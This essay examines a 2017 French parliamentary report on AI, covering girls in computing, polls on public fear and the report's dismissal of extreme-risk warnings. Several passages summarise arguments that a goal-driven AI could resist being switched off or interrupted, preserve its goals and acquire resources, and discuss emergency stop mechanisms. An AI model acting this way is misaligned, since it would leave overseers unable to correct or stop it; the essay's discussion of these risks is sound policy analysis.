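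The rapporteurs' argument is plausible, but there is stronger evidence that better data would reduce bias than that more varied programmers would. Senator Laure Darcos repeated the argument in 2024, citing facial recognition, which works better on white men than on black women. Too few photographs of black women in the training data could cause this, whoever wrote the program. Villani gave two reasons in 2018 that do not depend on bias: the field was short of skilled people, and women had a right to an equal part in work that would change society. These are firmer grounds for Proposal 11 than the rapporteurs' argument.

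### Computing and mathematics since the lycée reform

Schools have changed more than any other area these proposals cover. Since the lycée reform of 2019, all pupils in the first year of the general and technological lycée have taken a course in digital science and technology for an hour and a half a week. This largely meets the complaint that computing was optional, though only for the 68% of girls and 55% of boys who go to such a lycée. The rapporteurs can't take much credit for this, because the council that drafts school curricula had been working on a computing course since 2015.

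Pupils in the general lycée can then choose computing as one of three specialist subjects in the second year (*première*) and keep it as one of two in the final year (*terminale*). The figures below are for autumn 2024 and come from *La place des femmes dans les sciences* (Aeschlimann, Antoine and colleagues, 2025), a report by four senators.

| Subject and year | Pupils | Girls among them | Share of all girls | Share of all boys |
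|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, *première* | 36,905 | 19.1% | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Computing, *terminale* | 17,061 | 15.2% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Mathematics, *première* | 252,513 | 48.4% | 57.5% | 76.7% |
| Mathematics, *terminale* | 168,112 | 41.8% | 33.8% | 58.3% |

Only about 2,600 girls in France were taking computing as a specialist subject in their final year of school. Girls made up a smaller share of computing students in that year (*terminale*) than in the year before (*première*), which suggests that they drop the subject more often than boys. A compulsory introductory course has not been enough to interest many girls in the optional one.

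The reform gave pupils more computing, but it went against De Ganay and Gillot's condition that they also get more mathematics. Until 2023, mathematics was not a separate subject in the common curriculum for *première*, so many pupils could give it up at about 16. In 2018, before the reform, 18% of girls and 6% of boys in *terminale* had no specific mathematics course. By 2021 the figures were 49% and 30%, and they were much the same in 2024.

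The damage to scientific careers may be smaller than these figures suggest. Jean-Michel Blanquer, the minister responsible for the reform, told the senators that only about half of pupils in the old scientific stream had gone on to scientific studies, compared with nearly 90% of those who now chose science subjects. Sylvie Retailleau, a former minister for higher education, said the share of women in scientific higher education had stayed stable and pupils were now giving up mathematics before the baccalauréat instead of after it. But Aeschlimann and colleagues cited researchers who found that early choices follow stereotypes more closely and penalise pupils whose families know little about the system. In *terminale*, 58% of girls from mainly working-class families had given up mathematics, compared with 35% of girls whose parents were both managers or professionals.

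In February 2025 the education minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced that pupils in the third year of collège and the first year of lycée would take a short online course on AI from that autumn. This course is closer to the wording of Proposal 12 than the 2019 course was, but it is much smaller.

### From encouragement to quotas

Parliament returned to the subject several times, and its members became more willing to set numerical targets for women. At the June 2018 hearing, which the Office held jointly with the women's rights delegations of both chambers, Villani proposed a target of about 40% women in the years ahead. Isabelle Collet, a computer scientist who studies gender in education, warned the members against putting all the effort into encouraging girls, as though they lacked only courage. She said that institutions where women had durably made up 30% to 40% of computing students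 had achieved this through their own deliberate policies, without waiting for stereotypes to disappear.

On 7 March 2024 the Office and two Senate delegations held a morning of discussions on women in AI. Gérard Larcher, the president of the Senate, pointed out that women were more likely than men to hold jobs exposed to automation by AI, especially in services, and were a small minority in the field that would create new jobs. The 2017 report contains part of this argument, since its rapporteurs knew that many women in the digital sector were secretaries. But they covered retraining and the place of women in separate proposals, and never suggested training those secretaries for technical jobs in the same sector.

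The senators' report of October 2025 goes furthest. After eight months of work and interviews with nearly 120 people, Aeschlimann and colleagues made 20 recommendations, including a trial of quotas for women in scientific higher education, with dedicated grants and places in student residences. They traced the problem back much further than the rapporteurs had, to the first four months of primary school, when boys move clearly ahead of girls in mathematics after starting with almost the same results. The senators also said that sexism and violence in scientific courses are one reason women avoid or leave them, a subject missing from Proposal 11.

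They reported one finding that suggests publicity for science can have only a limited effect. Among the pupils Thomas Breda studied, 60% of boys were better at mathematics than at French, compared with 30% of girls. Many boys therefore choose science because they have weaker prospects elsewhere, while girls who are good at mathematics are often even better at French and can choose between the two.

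A quota works only if there are enough qualified candidates. The computing option, with 2,600 girls in *terminale*, would not supply enough on its own. But about 70,000 girls were taking mathematics as a special subject that year, and mathematics is the main preparation for a degree in AI. Universities that wanted more women on such degrees could recruit from that group without waiting for the lycée's computing classes to change.

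## Proposals on public awareness, and the report's dismissal of alarm

De Ganay and Gillot also aimed Proposals 13 to 15, and the public debate planned in Proposal 4, at people who would never take a computing course. All four proposals depend on an explanation of why the French were afraid of AI. The rapporteurs used much the same explanation to dismiss warnings about extreme risks, and that dismissal looks worse now than it did in 2017.

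### Fear as an obstacle to research

In the Assemblée nationale edition of their report, de Ganay and Gillot wrote that AI research could go only as far as society would accept, and that catastrophic images of AI reduced that acceptance. They blamed science fiction, particularly films such as *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and a press they considered mostly sensational or alarmist. They argued that people who knew how AI worked would be less afraid and could debate it calmly. Scholars of science communication call this view the deficit model because it attributes distrust to a lack of knowledge.

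The rapporteurs named no French research project that public fear had stopped or delayed. They met Cédric Sauviat, the president of a French association against AI, which wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research. They found his case well constructed but excessive, even unfounded. They also mentioned the economist Jacques Attali, who had called for a moratorium in late 2016, but neither the moratorium nor the ban had been adopted.

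The report's own account of the internet also counts against blaming fiction, because the fear of online fraud did not depend on films about killer robots. According to the report, people in the 1990s feared hacking, fraud and the uncontrolled use of personal data, and some of these fears turned out to be partly justified.

### What the polls measured

The evidence for a fearful public came from opinion polls, and the main French ones were these:

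| Poll | Commissioned or run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFOP, 2016 | Not stated | 67% saw benefits for individual and collective well-being; 65% worried about the growing autonomy of machines |
| Odoxa, May 2016 | The magazine *Stratégies* and Microsoft | 49% saw AI as an opportunity, 50% as a cause for fear |
| Online poll, undated | Orange and the news site 01net | 40% were afraid of AI, 60% were not |
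| IFOP, January 2017 | CNIL, the data protection authority | 64% saw algorithms as more of a threat |

When the government launched France IA, it announced that 65% of the French were worried about the development of AI, compared with 36% of Britons and 22% of Americans. The French figure came from the first IFOP poll, which measured a narrower worry about the autonomy of machines. The rapporteurs did not give the questions asked in the British and American polls, so the international comparison is of little use.

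If the same people answered both IFOP questions, at least 32% of them saw the benefits of AI and also worried about it. Holding both views is not irrational, and it is close to the position of the rapporteurs, who thought AI was mainly beneficial but said it would be dishonest to deny the risks.

The report warned that the online poll had reached people already comfortable with digital technology. It did not comment on Microsoft's part in the Odoxa poll, although the company sells AI.

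The CNIL poll was the best evidence for the deficit model. Of those questioned, 83% had heard of algorithms, but 52% did not know exactly what they were. A small majority, 53%, thought algorithms tended to produce errors, while 47% thought them reliable. People who knew more about algorithms trusted them more, and the rapporteurs repeated the CNIL's conclusion that explanation and transparency could help to build trust.

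The correlation is consistent with that conclusion but cannot prove it. People who know more about algorithms may be younger or better educated, or may work with computers, and any of these could make them more trusting. People who already like the technology may also make more effort to learn about it. To find out whether knowledge creates trust, a pollster would have to explain algorithms to a randomly chosen half of a sample and compare the two halves.

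People care about more than reliability. The 64% who saw a threat were thinking of the personal data that algorithms accumulate, and someone can see that as a threat while believing that the algorithms work perfectly. The rapporteurs also considered data and privacy a real ethical problem, a conclusion the public had reached independently.

### Stiegler's objection

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who directed a research institute at the Centre Pompidou, by contrast found it fairly reassuring that the public in the first IFOP poll saw dangers as well as promise, because people as well informed as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were very worried too. He said that digital technology was both a remedy and a poison, and that the poison seemed to be winning for the time being.

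The rapporteurs replied that nothing showed AI's drawbacks to be greater than its advantages at that stage, and that growing national and international vigilance should prevent this. Their reply answers only half of the objection, because the public could be right to worry about future harm even if AI was doing more good than harm in 2017. The rapporteurs also had not shown that the advantages were greater. Some of the vigilance they relied on came from people whose warnings they rejected. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind an open letter they criticised, was funding 37 research projects on preventing risks from AI.

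Virginie Tournay, a political scientist on the Office's scientific council, later criticised the deficit model in a discussion held for the Office's fortieth anniversary, which Henriet and Piednoir (2023) summarised in *L'OPECST, 40 ans de science au Parlement*. She said that a lack of scientific culture or popularisation could not fully explain how people react to scientific subjects. Once scientific findings enter public debate, she argued, they become political matters like any other, and the rules of scientific proof no longer govern them. She did not deny that a widening gap in knowledge between experts and citizens might feed distrust. But if she was right, a good television programme could explain how a program learns from examples without reducing disagreement over who should control it.

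### The ethics institute

Under Proposal 4, a national institute, or possibly a commission, for the ethics of AI and robotics would have led public debate. Two researchers, Max Dauchet and Laurence Devillers, had suggested a national ethics committee for AI to the rapporteurs. The rapporteurs wanted the institute to include social scientists, associations and non-governmental organisations as well as AI specialists. It would study unwanted side effects, coordinate research on explaining algorithms and advise the authorities.

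The rapporteurs suggested that private companies could help pay for the institute, and had in mind firms like those in the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had formed in September 2016. This was an odd choice, because elsewhere in the report they wondered whether such companies were using ethical initiatives to avoid discussing personal data and privacy. They gave the companies the benefit of the doubt, but an institute partly funded by those companies would find it hard to be more skeptical.

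France got a body of this kind in December 2019, when a pilot committee for digital ethics began work under the national ethics committee for health and life sciences. Devillers was one of its members. The government made it permanent in 2024 as the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique. It has published opinions on subjects such as chatbots and generative AI, so it is closer to the advisory role in Proposal 4 than to leading a national debate. Villani had also recommended an ethics committee in 2018, and his recommendation is the more likely origin, since the government had commissioned his report.

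### Campaigns with a message

Proposal 13 called for publicity campaigns, educational television and an international AI and robotics fair in France, a European counterpart to the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The rapporteurs also wanted the public to be taught that AI is mainly beneficial, that its risks can be anticipated and controlled, and that strong AI is unlikely to arrive. They used "strong AI" to mean, roughly, machines with intelligence comparable to or greater than ours. Companies could share the cost of this teaching too. De Ganay thought it deplorable that Apple's product launches never included an explanation of AI.

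A campaign can reasonably explain how image recognition works. But the ethics institute was supposed to help people debate whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, and it is difficult to hold that debate openly after paying for advertisements promoting one answer.

The rapporteurs' reassurances were not always sound. After the first death in a Tesla on autopilot, in May 2016, they pointed out that it had happened after 209 million kilometres of driving on autopilot, whereas there was one death for every 152 million kilometres on American roads. One death is far too few to establish a rate, and drivers use autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer than other roads.

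Their examples of good educational television included *La Faute à l'algo* ("Blame the algorithm"), a series of 23 six-minute episodes about real cases in which algorithms went wrong. The episodes are presented as messages sent back from 2098, when algorithms control society, to explain humanity's downfall. The series is a good argument against the rapporteurs' suspicion of fiction, because it uses an alarming story to teach people about real errors.

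Proposal 14, on the practical consequences of AI and robots, is less than a page long. Its stated purpose was to let workers and the public see the coming changes in a positive light, which is different from helping them understand what would happen to their jobs. De Ganay wanted something more ambitious, a debate on those consequences that would redefine a common project for society.

Proposal 15 dealt with sensational and alarmist uses of the idea of AI. Its most practical suggestion was to have the advertising industry's self-regulatory body check claims about AI, and to create a voluntary code for companies that use the term in their marketing. This would also have addressed inflated hopes, which the rapporteurs considered a danger because AI had already been through two cycles of excitement and disappointment.

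The rapporteurs had less to offer on films and the press. They promised to respect freedom of creation and expression, but suggested using existing legislation or professional codes to prevent "dérapages", or lapses, without saying what would count as a lapse or who would decide. A legal rule against alarmism would threaten that freedom in a way that encouraging journalism schools to teach balanced coverage does not, and it would require an official to know in advance which alarms were false. The rapporteurs' treatment of the most famous warning of the time suggests that such judgments could be badly wrong.

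### The open letter of January 2015

The rapporteurs said the public debate on AI began with an open letter in January 2015. Its first 700 signatories were mostly scientists and business leaders, and more than 5,000 people had signed within a year. The rapporteurs were struck that "no serious argument" supported the letter's warning about the supposed risk of AI turning malicious, but they believed it had still strengthened irrational fears. In their English summary, de Ganay and Gillot added that the warning had no scientific basis either.

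The letter was a few paragraphs long and contained little argument; the arguments were in a research agenda published with it. The letter did not predict malicious machines. Much later in the report, the rapporteurs themselves quoted it as saying that it was important to study how society could benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out that agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted more research on verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification does nothing unwanted), security against attack, and control (keeping people able to correct a system once it is running). They explained that control might be difficult because, even without malice, a system that chooses the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid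 being switched off, since it could not then complete the task. They expected AI to bring unprecedented benefits if it succeeded, and vigorously rejected the label "anti-AI".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the argument at greater length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it the same intermediate aims of surviving, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. If it were much more capable than people, it might harm them in pursuing these aims. Critics can dispute whether real systems would have such fixed goals, or whether one machine could become so much more powerful than everyone else. But the argument is a serious one, and the rapporteurs raised neither objection.

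They had the opportunity to consider this argument. They met Bostrom in Oxford and Stuart Russell in Berkeley, visited the Future of Life Institute, and cited Bostrom's book in a footnote. In another part of the report they accepted a version of the argument. They noted Google's research on programs that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them, called for emergency stop mechanisms, and described a French study of a military crisis caused by AI systems with no will to do harm. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, raised much the same concern as the research agenda. He told them that by the time anyone needed a "red button" it would already be too late, so operators should watch constantly for early signs of trouble.

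### "Pure fantasy"

The rapporteurs' position on superintelligence was more careful than their remarks on the letter. They wrote that it made no sense to deny that strong AI was possible, but that it was also unreasonable to predict when it would arrive, because nobody could demonstrate a date scientifically. They did not count superintelligence among the risks of the short and medium term, called talk of its imminence "pure fantasy", and considered the long-term threat uncertain.

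These statements are hard to reconcile. If scientists cannot predict when strong AI will arrive, they cannot rule out its arrival in the medium term. The rapporteurs never said how many years the medium term covered, which makes their forecast almost impossible to check.

Several of the rapporteurs' reasons for dismissing alarm concerned consciousness and understanding. They were sympathetic to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Even if this example shows that a program could behave intelligently without a mind, it does not show that such a program would be harmless, since the danger Russell and Bostrom described depends on what a system does. In a footnote, the rapporteurs quoted but did not answer a 1965 argument by the mathematician Irving John Good that does not depend on consciousness. Good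 argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Another reason was that the programs of the time were narrow. AlphaGo might be the best Go player ever, but it could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. This was a fair description of AI in 2017, and many researchers then agreed that human-level AI was far off. The report quoted some of them, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, Greg Corrado of Google and Rob High of IBM. The rapporteurs readily questioned the motives of technology companies that funded work on extreme risks, but did not question the motives of employees of the same companies who played the risks down.

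At the adoption meeting, Gillot's language was sometimes stronger than in the published text. The report blames AI's difficulties with public acceptance largely on catastrophic visions "without foundation", and she told her colleagues that these visions were mistaken and spread by "ignorant people". She named nobody, but the description hardly fits Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. She was more measured about strong AI, which she said was still very far off and might never come. Yet, strangely for someone asking others not to be alarmist, she also adapted a phrase of Raymond Aron's to say that, since peace with the machines was improbable, the task was to make war impossible.

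None of her colleagues challenged what she had said about the letter. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the Office's president, came closest when he insisted that every AI system and robot must remain under human control. Gillot agreed and said that this was the purpose of the red button.

### The question returns

On 6 July 2023, the Office held a public debate at the Senate on whether AI was a threat, according to Henriet and Piednoir. The rapporteurs had considered that question largely settled in 2017. It was one of four current controversies that the Office chose after an online consultation, alongside renewable energy, pesticides and carbon capture. The Office published the proceedings in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT became available.

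The Office returned to AI in a November 2024 report, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, by Alexandre Sabatou, Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin, and at a hearing on 2 April 2026. The three rapporteurs wanted a single international organisation to lead global AI governance. Le Déaut had suggested something similar at the 2017 meeting, when he asked whether UNESCO should supervise it.

In 2017 the French were anxious about AI and the Americans were relaxed, but public opinion has not kept to that pattern. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than in France. The questions differ from those of 2016, so the figures can't be used to measure a trend. Still, Americans use AI widely and live in the country that leads its development, and this familiarity has evidently not made them calm.

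Researchers now disagree about dates that the rapporteurs would have called fantasy. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform leading experts at almost every task before 2028, within eleven years of the Office's vote. Such forecasts depend heavily on judgement, and until recently the group expected slower progress, so its figures could easily change again.

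Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They also saw a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their view is closer to the rapporteurs' emphasis on practical problems. But Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, the first step of Good's argument, which de Ganay and Gillot had left in a footnote. They do not assume that superintelligence would follow.
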